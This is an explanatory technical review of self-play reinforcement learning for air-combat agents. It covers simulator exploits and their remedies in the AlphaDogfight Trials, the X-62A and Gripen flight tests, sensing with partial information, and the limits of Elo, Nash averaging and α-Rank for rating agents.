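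Shooting first at the merge is probably sound against an opponent who doesn't expect it, but the near-certain kills came largely from the simulator. They depended on a gun that hits instantly anywhere in its cone, exact knowledge of the target and, it seems, no danger of collision. Rerunning the Heron and Lockheed Martin agents with simulated shells, aiming errors and fatal collisions would be an easy way to test this. If the attack still won most fights after both agents had retrained, there would be little reason to call it an exploit.

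### Floors, rounding errors and missiles

Agents could also win when their opponent flew below the hard deck, the minimum altitude allowed. Pope and colleagues tested thirteen versions of their agent against three opponents, and 3,173 of those fights had a winner. In 116 of them (3.7%), the loser had flown below the hard deck. For the version that the team entered in the final, eight of its 191 wins came this way, and none of its losses did.

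Luring an opponent too low can work with real aircraft too. But the simulated floor is at 1,000 feet, and a real opponent in trouble can dive below that altitude to escape. An agent trained under the rule has never had to follow an opponent down there. The Lockheed Martin team treated losses at the floor mainly as a weakness to fix in the agent. If an opponent forced many of them, the team took it as a sign that the agent needed a flying policy with better low-altitude tactics.

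A training scheme can also reward an agent for an accident it didn't cause. Under Greco's zero-sum reward, when one aircraft crashes alone, the other receives a bonus equal to the penalty, even if it was nowhere near. Early in training, when crashes are common, an agent could collect that bonus just by staying airborne. Greco's main experiment instead penalised each agent for its own unsafe flying, because the agents learned more effectively that way. One agent still came to dominate the other, landing an average of 15 shots per test fight to its partner's 1.7. That gap is far too large to be luck, even with only ten test fights.

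Rounding differences between graphics processors were a subtler problem, and they could reverse the result of a fight. They were only about a millionth, but the agent sets its controls 50 times a second, and each difference changes the situation in which it makes its next decision. To address this, Pope and colleagues cut the network's inputs to six decimal places and its control outputs to two.

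Rounding hides a difference of a millionth unless an output sits almost exactly on the boundary between two rounded values. If outputs are spread evenly, this happens about once in 10,000 outputs. An agent produces 2,000 control values in ten seconds, so roughly one ten-second fight in five would contain a mismatch. Each mismatch would also change a control by a hundredth instead of a millionth. The remedy works best for short fights because longer ones are more likely to contain a mismatch.

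No agent learned to exploit the rounding. It matters because a real aircraft differs from its model by far more than a millionth, so the winner of any single simulated fight is weak evidence of who would win the same fight in the air. The average result may be more stable, since the reversals went both ways. Testers can check this by repeating each match-up with small random disturbances.

Long-range combat leaves more room for simulator errors, because a missile flies itself for half a minute after launch and whether it hits depends on how the software models its motor, drag and guidance. If a simulated missile lost too little speed in turns, for example, both copies of the agent would learn to fire early and from too far away. If it too easily lost targets flying at right angles to it, both would learn to rely on that manoeuvre to escape. Either error would affect both copies equally, so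 neither would gain an advantage over the other.

### Remedies and their limits

Correcting the model is the most direct remedy and works for known errors, but it slows training. The flight model used so much computing power that Pope and colleagues could run only 21 copies of the fight at once on a cloud machine with 64 processors. Training one of their flying policies took up to a month. A simulator that also tracked hundreds of shells would allow fewer practice fights for the same money.

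Another remedy is domain randomization, which randomly varies quantities such as weight, thrust or control delay within a range from one training fight to the next. The agent then has to learn tactics that work across the range. Pope and colleagues name domain randomization as future work in preparing their agent for real aircraft.

Randomization can still leave an exploit in place, because the agent learns whatever works best on average. In the invented example, if half the training fights use the generous gun and half use a realistic one, the head-on attack beats an early turn in 55% of fights, midway between 70% and 40%, and self-play would still choose it. The attack wins less than half the time only when the generous gun appears in fewer than a third of fights. Training for the worst case avoids this problem, and researchers did something similar for the small fixed-wing drone whose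 adversary altered its aerodynamics. However, an agent trained this way may be too cautious when the worst case doesn't apply.

Developers can also randomize only what they have thought to include. A simulator without collisions has no collision setting to vary.

Constraints remove a suspect tactic outright. A developer could penalise an agent for passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or for shooting from the front, and Bell says that Heron could have made its agent put more weight on its own safety. Such constraints are necessary before an agent flies near people. But if every member of the self-play training pool obeys them, none attacks head-on, and the agent never learns how to respond to an enemy that does. It's safer to constrain only the agent that will fly and let its training opponents break the rules.

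Testing in a second simulator can reveal unsuspected errors, provided that its own errors are different. Two simulators that share an aerodynamic model or the same cone-shaped gun will give the same wrong results. The choice of opponent also matters. In the invented example, two head-on agents split their fights evenly in both simulators, so moving them to the more realistic one would reveal nothing. A new exploiter trained there would learn to turn and would win 60% of its fights.

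Flying small drones is a cheap step between simulation and flying a fighter. After the contest, Darcey planned to put Heron's agent on commercial drones with a wingspan of two or three feet, chosen partly because the company expected to crash them. At first, the drone would fight a virtual opponent, with the same perfect information about it that the agent had in the contest. Only the aircraft would be real, so any new failure would point to the flight model or the controls. Heron would then make the information more realistic, find out where the agent failed, and improve it. But a small drone doesn't handle like an F-16, so success would be better evidence for the training method than for the policy that beat Banger.

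### The X-62A and Gripen E flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved on to a full-sized jet, the X-62A (also called VISTA). It is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it with safety pilots on board. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the programme's industry partners included EpiSci and Lockheed Martin, which had both competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

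AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, says there were no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, for which he gives no figures. In September 2023, an agent flew the jet in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team had built up to this in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over.

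The tests included nose-to-nose passes. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. If they didn't get much closer, the flights included little of the close-range flying that made Heron's attack so effective, since a perfect simulated pass does only 16% of its damage beyond 2,000 feet. The Air Force's training rules would have prohibited the attack anyway, unless the test team had a waiver.

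Fortune (2024) reports about two dozen similar flights between that first dogfight and early May 2024. Engineers put the flight data back into the simulator, where the agents trained further. The team also learned to update the AI software quickly. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said "it's all guesswork" until an agent flies.

Feeding flight data back into the simulator is probably the best available remedy for errors in the flight model, at least at the speeds and angles the jet has flown. It does much less to correct the gun model, because Air Force rules require crews to carry no ammunition or to make the gun safe before they practise gun attacks (only the A-10 is exempt). A mock dogfight between two real jets therefore still needs a rule for deciding which shots would have hit. If that rule resembles the simulator's cone, the agent can exploit it in flight as it did in the simulator.

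The published results are mostly judgements by officials and reporters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the jet in May 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called the contest between the AI and a pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours "roughly an even fight". Fortune reports that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Both accounts could be true of different versions. Frequent updates make the results harder to interpret, because each update produces a slightly different agent. If the two dozen flights covered only four versions, each version flew about six times on average.

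In the 2020 simulator, the agents from Heron and Lockheed Martin won all ten of their fights against graduates of the Weapons Instructor Course. An evenly matched agent would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so something changed between those results and a roughly even fight in the air. Part of the agents' earlier advantage may have come from errors in the simulator. The agents, the information they received and the rules may also have differed, and the human pilots were now flying a real aircraft instead of wearing a headset.

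The Swedish aircraft maker Saab announced in June 2025 that it had completed the first test flights of Centaur, an AI pilot developed by the defence company Helsing, on its Gripen E fighter. First flights show that an agent can control the jet. To find out whether its tactics depend on a simulator error, testers would have to fly the same match-up from the same starting positions in the simulator and in the air, then compare the win rates. If a tactic wins 70% of the time in simulation and 40% in the air, about 15 real fights would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true win rates are 60% and 50%, it would take about 150.

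## Full information in training, partial information in combat

The X-62A flights tested AI agents under real physics, but the agents still knew more than a pilot in combat would. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent got its opponent's data from the opponent itself, in fewer than 100 numbers, rather than from sensors. Real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, and someone has to decide how to reduce that to something a policy can use. An enemy won't report its own position, so an agent in combat will have to work with sensor readings that may be wrong, late or missing.

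### Where the missing information comes from

Partial observability, or having only noisy or incomplete information, has four main sources in air combat:

- **Noise.** Sensors make errors. Search lists false alarms from radar warning receivers, which detect other people's radar, and ambiguous readings of range and speed from the fighter's own radar.
- **Blind sectors.** A sensor covers only part of the sky. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, simulate a search radar that covers 120° either side of the nose and a fire-control radar that covers 60°. An opponent directly behind appears on neither.
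- **Delay.** A fighter's radar has to divide its work between searching for new targets and revisiting known ones, as *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, so its information about each target ages between visits. In one second, a 9g turn takes an aircraft about 145 feet off its predicted path. Seen from 1,000 feet away, that is an error of up to 8°.
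- **Concealment and deception.** An opponent can switch off a radar that would give it away, jam the agent's radar, or release decoys.

Designers can write noise, blind sectors and delay into a simulator as fixed rules. Concealment is harder to model because the opponent can choose whatever works best against a particular agent.

Many studies avoid the problem of partial information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies, half of which model no radar. In three others, the opponent is always visible and the radar is used only to lock on and guide missiles.

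### Perfect information and the gun

The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rates of rotation and health. Pope and colleagues state that it added no sensor noise to these values. Aviation Today reports that the contest's co-host, a graduate of the Air Force weapons school, called the Heron agent's targeting "superhuman".

The contest's narrow gun cone made exact information especially valuable. Suppose an agent points its nose exactly where it believes the opponent to be, but its estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ degrees both vertically and horizontally. The probability that the opponent is really within 1° of the nose is

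$$1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The table applies this to the head-on pass from the previous section, where perfect aim does 0.93 damage to an opponent with a health of 1. The error sizes are invented.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the time on target | Average damage in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 |
| 0.5° | 86% | 0.80 |
| 1° | 39% | 0.36 |
| 2° | 12% | 0.11 |

An error of just 1° cuts the damage from a nearly fatal pass to about a third of the opponent's health. An agent could reduce the error by combining several readings, but a head-on pass lasts less than two seconds.

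Errors in velocity matter too. In a public question-and-answer session quoted by Aviation Today, Heron engineer Ben Bell said that his agent set its controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about 50 times. He said that to line up a shot, the agent had to predict whether its path over the next three seconds would keep the opponent in the cone. An error of 10 knots in the opponent's estimated sideways speed would put the predicted position off by 51 feet after three seconds, or about 3° at 1,000 feet. The agent could correct its aim as new readings arrived, but only if those readings were accurate enough.

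### A worked example with a hidden opponent

Missing information can change which tactic is best, as well as how well an agent carries it out. Suppose an opponent has just disappeared into a blind sector and is now on either the left or the right. The agent can turn hard to one side, or stay wide, keeping its distance until it knows more. These invented numbers give the probability that the agent wins:

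| | Opponent on the left | Opponent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 80% | 10% |
| Turn right | 10% | 80% |
| Stay wide | 55% | 55% |

With full information, the agent should always turn towards the opponent, and it wins 80% of its fights. If it can't see which side the opponent is on and both are equally likely, turning wins only 45%, so staying wide is better because it wins 55%. If the agent believes the opponent is on the left with probability $p$, turning left wins with probability $0.1 + 0.7p$, which is better than staying wide only when $p$ is above about 64%.

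The agent therefore needs a belief (a probability for each possible situation) and memory to form a good one. Say a sensor reports the correct side 75% of the time, with independent errors. After one reading, the agent is 75% sure, so it turns and wins 62.5% of its fights. If a second reading agrees with the first, the agent is 90% sure and wins 73% of its fights by turning. If the readings disagree, it should stay wide. Using both readings raises its average win rate to 66%. An agent that sees only the latest reading can't tell whether the two agree.

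Predictability also does more harm when the two sides choose without seeing each other. If staying wide won only 40% of fights, the agent would do best to turn left or right at random, which wins 45% wherever the opponent goes. An agent that always turned left would win just 10% against an opponent that had learned to exploit this by going right, which full information would have prevented.

An agent's beliefs can also overfit to its training opponents. If those opponents went left 80% of the time, self-play would teach the agent to turn left whenever it lost sight of one, and it would win 66% of those fights. A new opponent that always went right would beat it 90% of the time. The agent would lose because it still expected opponents to go left, even though its sensors worked as they did in training.

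The opponent could also use a decoy that makes both sensor readings show the wrong side. An agent that has never met the decoy trusts the readings, turns the wrong way and wins 10% of the fights that include it. If the opponent uses the decoy in between a fifth and about half of fights, two matching readings no longer justify a turn. The agent then does best to stay wide every time, and its win rate falls to 55%, the same as if it had no sensor. If the opponent uses the decoy more often than that, the readings become informative again and the agent should turn the opposite way from what they show, so the opponent has to be unpredictable too.

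### Stacking past observations

The simplest way to give a policy memory is to include its last few observations in each input, a method called state stacking. Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) tested it in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, one of the early studies of self-play with noisy information.

Their simulator is much simpler than the AlphaDogfight one. Two aircraft move in a flat, closed box at 4 to 8 metres per second, and at each step an agent can change its heading by 10° and its speed by 0.1 metres per second. An agent wins by getting behind its opponent, 10 to 100 metres away, with its nose pointed within 30° of the opponent. The software adds random errors to the opponent's position and heading, then uses those values to calculate the distance and angles the agent observes, so these are consistent with one another at each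 step.

The table gives the highest scores reached in training without self-play, for different amounts of position noise and numbers of stacked observations.

| Position noise | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 105.1 | 106.9 | 104.6 |
| 3 | 102.8 | 102.1 | 101.6 | 102.8 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
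| 40 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

Stacking made almost no difference at the two lowest noise levels. At the highest noise level, stacking eight observations more than doubled the score, but the result was still less than half of what an agent achieved with very little noise.

Tasbas and colleagues don't make clear whether the noise figures are variances or standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, perfect averaging of eight independent readings would reduce a noise of 20 to about 7. Interpolating in the first column gives an estimated score of about 81 at that noise level, but the actual score was 70.5. Some shortfall is natural because the opponent moves between readings.

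Stacking works here because the errors are random and independent, so they partly cancel. It wouldn't remove a constant error, such as a sensor always reading 5° too far left. A decoy that gave eight consistent readings could also make the agent more confident in a false position.

The stack also omits everything outside its window. At 50 decisions a second, eight observations cover less than a fifth of a second. At the 0.4-second interval that Sun and Tan use for long-range combat, they cover about three seconds, while a missile can fly for half a minute. An agent that lost its missile warning for four seconds would have no record that anyone had fired at it. Search's own experiments used a stack of four sets of sensor returns, with no data on the aircraft's internal state, but the task was to fly through a tunnel.

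### Self-play under noise

Tasbas and colleagues then trained agents by self-play, with position noise of 10 and heading noise of 1. Each agent fought a frozen copy of itself, which was replaced with the newest version every 50,000 steps. They made the copy choose random actions some of the time to vary its strength. They tested each finished agent in 1,000 fights from random starting positions against an agent trained without self-play, which it had not met in training. A fight with no winner after 200 steps counted as a tie.

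| Random actions by the training opponent | Self-play agent's wins | Losses | Ties | Score with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 726 | 99 | 175 | 81% |
| 20% | 753 | 102 | 145 | 83% |
| 50% | 758 | 109 | 133 | 82% |
| 90% | 574 | 309 | 117 | 63% |

The published "win probability" leaves out ties, which raises the figure for the first agent to 88%. Tasbas and colleagues conclude that stronger training opponents produced better agents, but chance could explain the differences among the first three results. Performance dropped only when the training opponent moved almost entirely at random. An opponent that chooses half its actions deliberately may still fly well enough to teach the agent, since one random action turns it by at most 10° and the next deliberate one can turn it back.

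The agent trained against the nearly random opponent still won almost twice as many fights as it lost. So the agent trained without self-play was probably weak, which would explain some of the 726 wins. Self-play against capable opponents did better than self-play against nearly random ones by 18 to 19 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show how strong any of the agents were.

The noise was also small compared with the aiming error the task allowed. At 50 metres, a sideways error of one standard deviation shifts the opponent's apparent bearing by about 4° or 11°, depending on how one interprets the noise figure. Both are well within the 30° firing angle, but either would have been enough to cause a miss in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

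Training and testing used the same noise, and neither aircraft could affect it, so the agents could learn to cope with unreliable readings but not to make their opponent's readings less reliable. For example, flying behind the opponent didn't make an agent harder to see, and turning away didn't break a radar lock.

### Networks that remember

A recurrent network carries a summary of the past from one decision to the next, so its memory has no fixed time limit. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, learn during training what to keep and discard. Their memory can span gaps in observation that are too long for a stack, such as the time an opponent spends behind the aircraft.

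Pierron and Lahire describe two dogfighting studies from 2023 that use recurrent networks. Bae and colleagues gave their agent a forward-facing radar whose errors grow with distance, and an LSTM to combine the readings. Kong and colleagues limited radar to a cone reaching 20 nautical miles, let teammates share information only within 6,000 feet of each other, and used GRUs. *An Intelligent Maneuver Decision-Making Approach for Air Combat* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of occasional gaps in information about the opponent. It uses a transformer, a network that can refer back to earlier observations directly.

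A network with memory can get good results on a test that requires little memory. In Bae and colleagues' simulator, simplified rules for eyesight let an agent detect an opponent outside its radar cone, so the network had less to remember than it would have with radar alone.

Memory also makes an agent harder to examine. A tester can put an agent without memory in any position and see what it does, but the response of an agent with memory also depends on how the fight reached that position. A test that begins with an empty memory could miss a mistake that appears only after a minute of combat, and an exploiter could use that minute to mislead the agent. The memory summary is a list of unlabeled numbers, so a tester can't directly read the agent's estimate of where its opponent is.

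### Critics that see everything

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks together, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Only the policy flies the aircraft after training, so the critic can train on information that the policy will never have. Researchers call such a critic privileged, and in team combat they call the arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution.

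In the worked example, an agent that turns left wins either 80% or 10% of the time, depending on where the opponent is, which the agent can't observe. A critic that receives data on both aircraft can use the win rate for the actual case, which helps separate bad luck from a bad decision. This gives the policy a clearer training signal, though it must still act without the opponent's position.

The disadvantage is that the true state may not show whether the agent has detected the opponent. Suppose the agent briefly turns its radar towards a blind sector and finds the opponent there. The aircraft have barely moved, so a critic that receives only their true positions will predict almost the same result as before. It can therefore undervalue searching, although searching may win the fight. One remedy is to give the critic the policy's observations and memory as well as the true state.

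A privileged critic doesn't make up for information the policy lacks in combat. The critic's predictions during training shouldn't count as evidence of the policy's performance. A fair test would run the policy alone, with the sensors it will have in combat.

### Radar and missile warnings beyond visual range

Recent studies of combat beyond visual range model more of the relevant sensors, but the agents often still receive information that those sensors might not provide. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* describes its two-against-two fights as partially observable. Each agent sees 19 numbers: eight about its own aircraft, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. The agent sees nothing about the second enemy, which is a real limitation, but it does see the nearest enemy's distance, direction and closing speed,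 and more about the missile than a simple warning. The critic sees the full state. The policy has no memory, so when the other enemy becomes the nearest, the agent can't use anything it observed about that enemy earlier.

The close-range policies in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy. Limits like these keep the input small, but they don't represent what a sensor would miss. A real radar might detect a distant aircraft ahead and miss a close one behind.

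Pierron and Lahire explain that in BVR Gym, the agent always sees the enemy aircraft but can't track a missile after launch, so it has to infer the threat.

Lv and colleagues model the sensors in more detail. In their simulator, an F-16's search radar has a range of 120 kilometres, its fire-control radar 65 and its warning receiver 80. The receiver can detect a missile's radar from farther away than that radar can detect the aircraft, so the agent gets a warning when an incoming missile switches its radar on. The agent can also turn each of its own radars on or off, which should let it conceal itself. It trains first by imitating a rule-based expert and then by self-play.

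However, the list of the agent's observations always includes the target's position and velocity and the relative positions of up to two incoming missiles. Lv and colleagues don't say that these entries disappear when the radar is off or the target is out of range. Normally, an agent that switches off its radar loses information about its target's position but becomes harder to locate. If the entries remain, neither would happen in self-play, because each agent would still observe the other's position.

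One of the ten test opponents varies its radar scanning so that its target can't predict when it will lock on. The trained agent won more than 70% of its 120 fights against this opponent. But the agent's observations don't include the opponent's radar activity, so the irregular scanning can't have misled it. The result shows that the agent could beat that script, but it is little evidence that the agent can resist deception.

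Sun and Tan tie sensing to weapons more closely. Each aircraft type can have its own radar settings, and when the agent tries to fire, the software checks that the radar is tracking a suitable target. Their simulator supports self-play, but they leave self-play experiments for future work. They also describe the simulator's electronic warfare and countermeasures as incomplete.

More detailed radar models are also hard to build, because the performance of military radars is usually classified. *Advancing Autonomous BVR Air Combat* (2026) acknowledges that its decision-making method is sensitive to the accuracy of the simulator. An agent trained against a guessed radar model may learn tactics that evade the simulated radar but not the real one.

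### Whether self-play teaches deception

In principle, self-play can teach deception. Poker programs trained by self-play learn to bluff without being programmed to, because the rules hide each player's cards and a bet changes the opponent's estimate of them. For a similar tactic to emerge in air combat, an agent must be able to affect what its opponent observes, and the opponent must rely on that observation enough for a false one to cause a mistake.

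Adding random noise to a simulator provides neither. In Tasbas and colleagues' study, self-play could make agents robust only to the noise that the designers chose. Agents could still feint, because knowing an opponent's exact position doesn't reveal the opponent's next move. But a feint hides only what an aircraft intends to do, unlike radar silence or a decoy, which hides the aircraft itself.

In studies that do include concealment or jamming, the designers often build the tactic in. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), the designers decided that a drone should avoid detection, and the drone learned how to do it. It predicts an enemy's path and flies around the edge of the enemy's radar coverage. A separate agent controls the drone during this stage of the mission, and the designers made that agent cautious through the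 weights in its reward. If the enemy detects the drone anyway, an agent that specialises in sharp evasive turns takes over.

Other work treats deceiving a sensor as a separate task. *Intelligent decision-making of airborne terminal infrared composite jamming* (2026) trains an agent to protect an aircraft with infrared decoys and laser jamming, and reports better survival than with a set of fixed rules. *基于离线奖励回填机制的智能协同干扰策略学习方法*, a Chinese study of cooperative jamming, trains several jammers together and reports that they covered more than 95% of the signals they were meant to disrupt. Acting against a missile's seeker or a set of radio-frequency signals, as these agents do, is a different problem from deceiving another agent that can learn to expect the deception.

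Rudolph and colleagues cite earlier work that treated jamming as a contest between two learners, applying a form of fictitious self-play to a radar and its jammer. They also cite work on self-play in dogfights with imperfect information. Combining the two would let each aircraft decide when to use its radar, when to jam and how to manoeuvre, with each choice changing what the other side sees. The opponent pool would matter even more than it does under full information. For example, an agent that only faces opponents without decoys has no incentive to learn that a clear radar track can be false, and an agent that has learned this may forget it if decoys disappear from the pool.

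To check whether a tactic works by deception, a tester could repeat the same fights while giving the targeted agent its opponent's true position. If the tactic still wins as often, it was probably good flying, but if its advantage disappears, it depended on what the agent couldn't see. The agent would first need some training with the extra information, since an unfamiliar input could itself disrupt its flying. To look for deceptions the designers hadn't thought of, the tester could then freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it that controls its own radar, jammer and decoys as well as its aircraft.

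## Rating an agent beyond its own league

Developers usually sum up an agent's strength in one number, such as an average win rate or an Elo rating. Both depend on which opponents the agent fought, and in a league those are mostly earlier versions of itself and agents trained alongside it. An agent can therefore climb the league's ratings without getting any better against opponents from outside the league.

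### How an Elo rating works

Each agent has a rating $r$. The difference between two ratings gives a predicted probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each fight, both ratings move by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(S - \hat{p}_{ij}),$$

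where $S$ is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The step size $K$ was 16 or 32 in Arpad Elo's original system.

Suppose an agent rated 1,600 fights one rated 1,500, with $K = 32$. The formula gives the stronger agent a 64% chance of winning. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.36 = 11.5$ points and its opponent loses the same number. If it loses, it loses 20.5 points.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle when each agent's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Elo therefore gets the totals right, but it can be wrong about every individual match-up.

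This happens in the three-tactic example. Each tactic wins half its fights overall, so all three get the same rating and the formula predicts an even fight between any two of them. But each tactic loses 70% of its fights against one of the others.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real case among Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including an older one called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network.

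| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The three programs form a cycle, in which each tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, an extension that gives each agent a few extra numbers to describe its style, predicted the right favourite in all three.

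### Entering the same opponent twice

Suppose the head-on agent enters the three-tactic contest twice, under two names. Every agent flies as before, but the sidestepper, which beats the head-on agent, now has two easy opponents instead of one. Its average win rate over its three opponents is $(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.57$. Both head-on entries average 0.50, and the early turner drops to 0.43.

Elo ratings are wrong in the same way. If every entry fights every other equally often, the sidestepper's rating settles about 35 points above the head-on agents' and the early turner's about 35 below. The formula then gives the sidestepper a 60% chance of beating the early turner, but the early turner wins 70% of their fights.

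Leagues are full of near-copies because they keep adding frozen versions of the same few agents. AlphaStar's league held almost 900 players descended from twelve. A tactic that beats one large family will look strong in such a league. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same problem with Elo rankings of language models, and Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that it leaves the rankings open to cheating. On a public leaderboard where anyone can submit test questions, someone could raise a favourite model's rating by submitting many versions of a question it answers well. An air-combat developer could accidentally do the same by running a hundred test fights from nearly the same starting position.

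### Uneven pairings

Elo can also rank agents wrongly because of who fights whom. Take four invented agents:

| Win rate | Against Y | Against P | Against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| Y | | 58% | 75% |
| P | | | 60% |

X beats Y, and does better than Y against both P and Q. But suppose X fights only P, Y fights only Q, and P and Q also fight each other. X scores 60% against P, which puts it about 70 points above P. P also scores 60% against Q, so X is rated about 141 points above Q. Y scores 75% against Q, which puts it 191 points above Q. Y is therefore rated 50 points higher than X, and more fights with the same pairings won't correct the error.

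Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that this can happen even with unlimited data and no cycles. They prove that Elo ranks players in the same order as their average win rates if everyone meets everyone equally often, but training systems rarely pair agents that way. APL's Coliseum, for example, drew highly rated opponents more often, so the ratings affected the pairings that produced the next ratings. The easy remedy is to rate agents in a separate round robin and leave training results out.

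The same study also contains the best defence of Elo. Its statistical test rejected Elo's underlying model on all eight datasets, which included chess, tennis, StarCraft and Go. But when the researchers predicted the next result from earlier ones, Elo or a close relative did best on seven of the eight. More flexible methods can represent cycles, but they need many games per player to avoid fitting noise. The exception to Elo's lead was Hearthstone, which had only 27 kinds of card deck and thousands of games for each.

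As in Hearthstone, air-combat developers usually have a few dozen agents and a simulator that can run as many fights as they want, so they have little reason to rate an agent with a single number.

### The full table and the worst result

The simplest alternative is to publish the whole payoff table. This requires no assumption of transitivity, and exact copies are easy to spot because their rows match. With 13 agents there are 78 pairings, so 100 fights per pairing makes 7,800 fights, which a simulator can manage. However, the table doesn't identify a single best agent, and someone usually has to choose which one to field.

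A cautious developer could choose the agent with the highest worst-case win rate, which is its win rate against its hardest opponent. In the three-tactic example this is 30% for every tactic, and entering the head-on agent twice doesn't change it. This score assumes that the adversary will find the agent's worst match-up in the table.

When an agent is rated by its win rate against its worst opponent, one unlucky pairing can decide the rating. If an agent has a true 50% win rate against each of ten opponents and fights each one 20 times, its lowest observed win rate will typically be about a third. Adding opponents increases this bias, so agents tested against more opponents look worse.

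Worst-case scores can also fail to separate agents. Anne and colleagues compared four ways of evolving Pong players, and the best player on each side typically won between 54% and 64% of its contests. But every player had at least one opponent against which it scored no points, so all four methods got a worst-case score of 0.00, even though their Elo ranks differed.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a compromise. The method finds a mixture of agents that no agent in the table can beat on average, then scores each agent by its expected result against that mixture. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the most evenly spread one.

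In the three-tactic example, the mixture is one third of each tactic, and every tactic scores 50% against it. If the head-on agent appears twice, each copy makes up a sixth of the mixture, and every agent still scores 50%. Extra copies of weak agents make no difference either, so a developer can include every available agent without checking for duplicates.

A small change in one result can sharply change the scores this method gives. Suppose the head-on agent improves until it wins 49% of its fights against the sidestepper, with the other results unchanged. The tactics still form a cycle. The mixture is now about 49% head-on, 49% sidestep and 2% early turn, and all three still score 50%. If the head-on agent instead wins 51%, it beats both of the others and makes up the whole mixture. The early turner's score then drops from 50% to 30%, although none of its own results have changed. A developer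 can't distinguish 49% from 51% with a hundred fights, so chance would decide whether the early turner scores 50% or 30%.

Nash averaging also ignores most of the data when a few agents dominate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same problem with sets of tasks, where an agent's score may depend on just a few of them. The paper also finds that ignoring duplicate tasks has counter-intuitive effects. Duplicates can reflect how common a situation is. If most real fights began at a neutral merge, a test with mostly neutral starts would be fair, and a method that discounted the repeats would remove that weighting.

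Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which they sum up as "garbage in, garbage out". The mixture can contain only agents entered in the league, so an agent with a perfect Nash average there may lose every fight against a tactic that none of those agents used.

Nash averaging's guarantees also hold only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris and colleagues extend its protection against copies to games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests are not opposed. Their method finds a stable joint plan for all the players and rates each option by how much a player would lose by switching to it. The method would suit team fights better, but it too can rate only the options in the table.

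### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) uses a model from evolutionary biology. The model starts with a population of pilots who all fly the same tactic. Occasionally one pilot tries another tactic, which either dies out or takes over. The method follows this process for a very long time and scores each tactic by the share of time it dominates.

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the probability that a newcomer takes over:

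$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta f}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta f}},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the newcomer's advantage in payoff, $m$ is the size of the population, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly success breeds imitation. Take a population of 50. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a tactic with an advantage of 0.2 takes over 3.1% of the time, and one with a disadvantage of 0.2 still takes over 1.2% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, the better tactic takes over 86% of the time and the worse one practically never does.

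Rock, paper and scissors each score one third, as the three tactics would. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games research, adds that α-Rank, unlike Nash equilibria, is practical to compute in games with many players.

But copying an agent can still change α-Rank's scores. With a very large $\alpha$, entering the head-on agent twice raises the sidestepper's score to 40% and leaves 20% for the early turner and 20% for each copy. This happens because an early-turn population now has two possible invaders that beat it, so it is replaced twice as fast. A very large $\alpha$ also makes a 51% win rate count almost as much as a 99% one, so noise in close match-ups can easily change the ranking.

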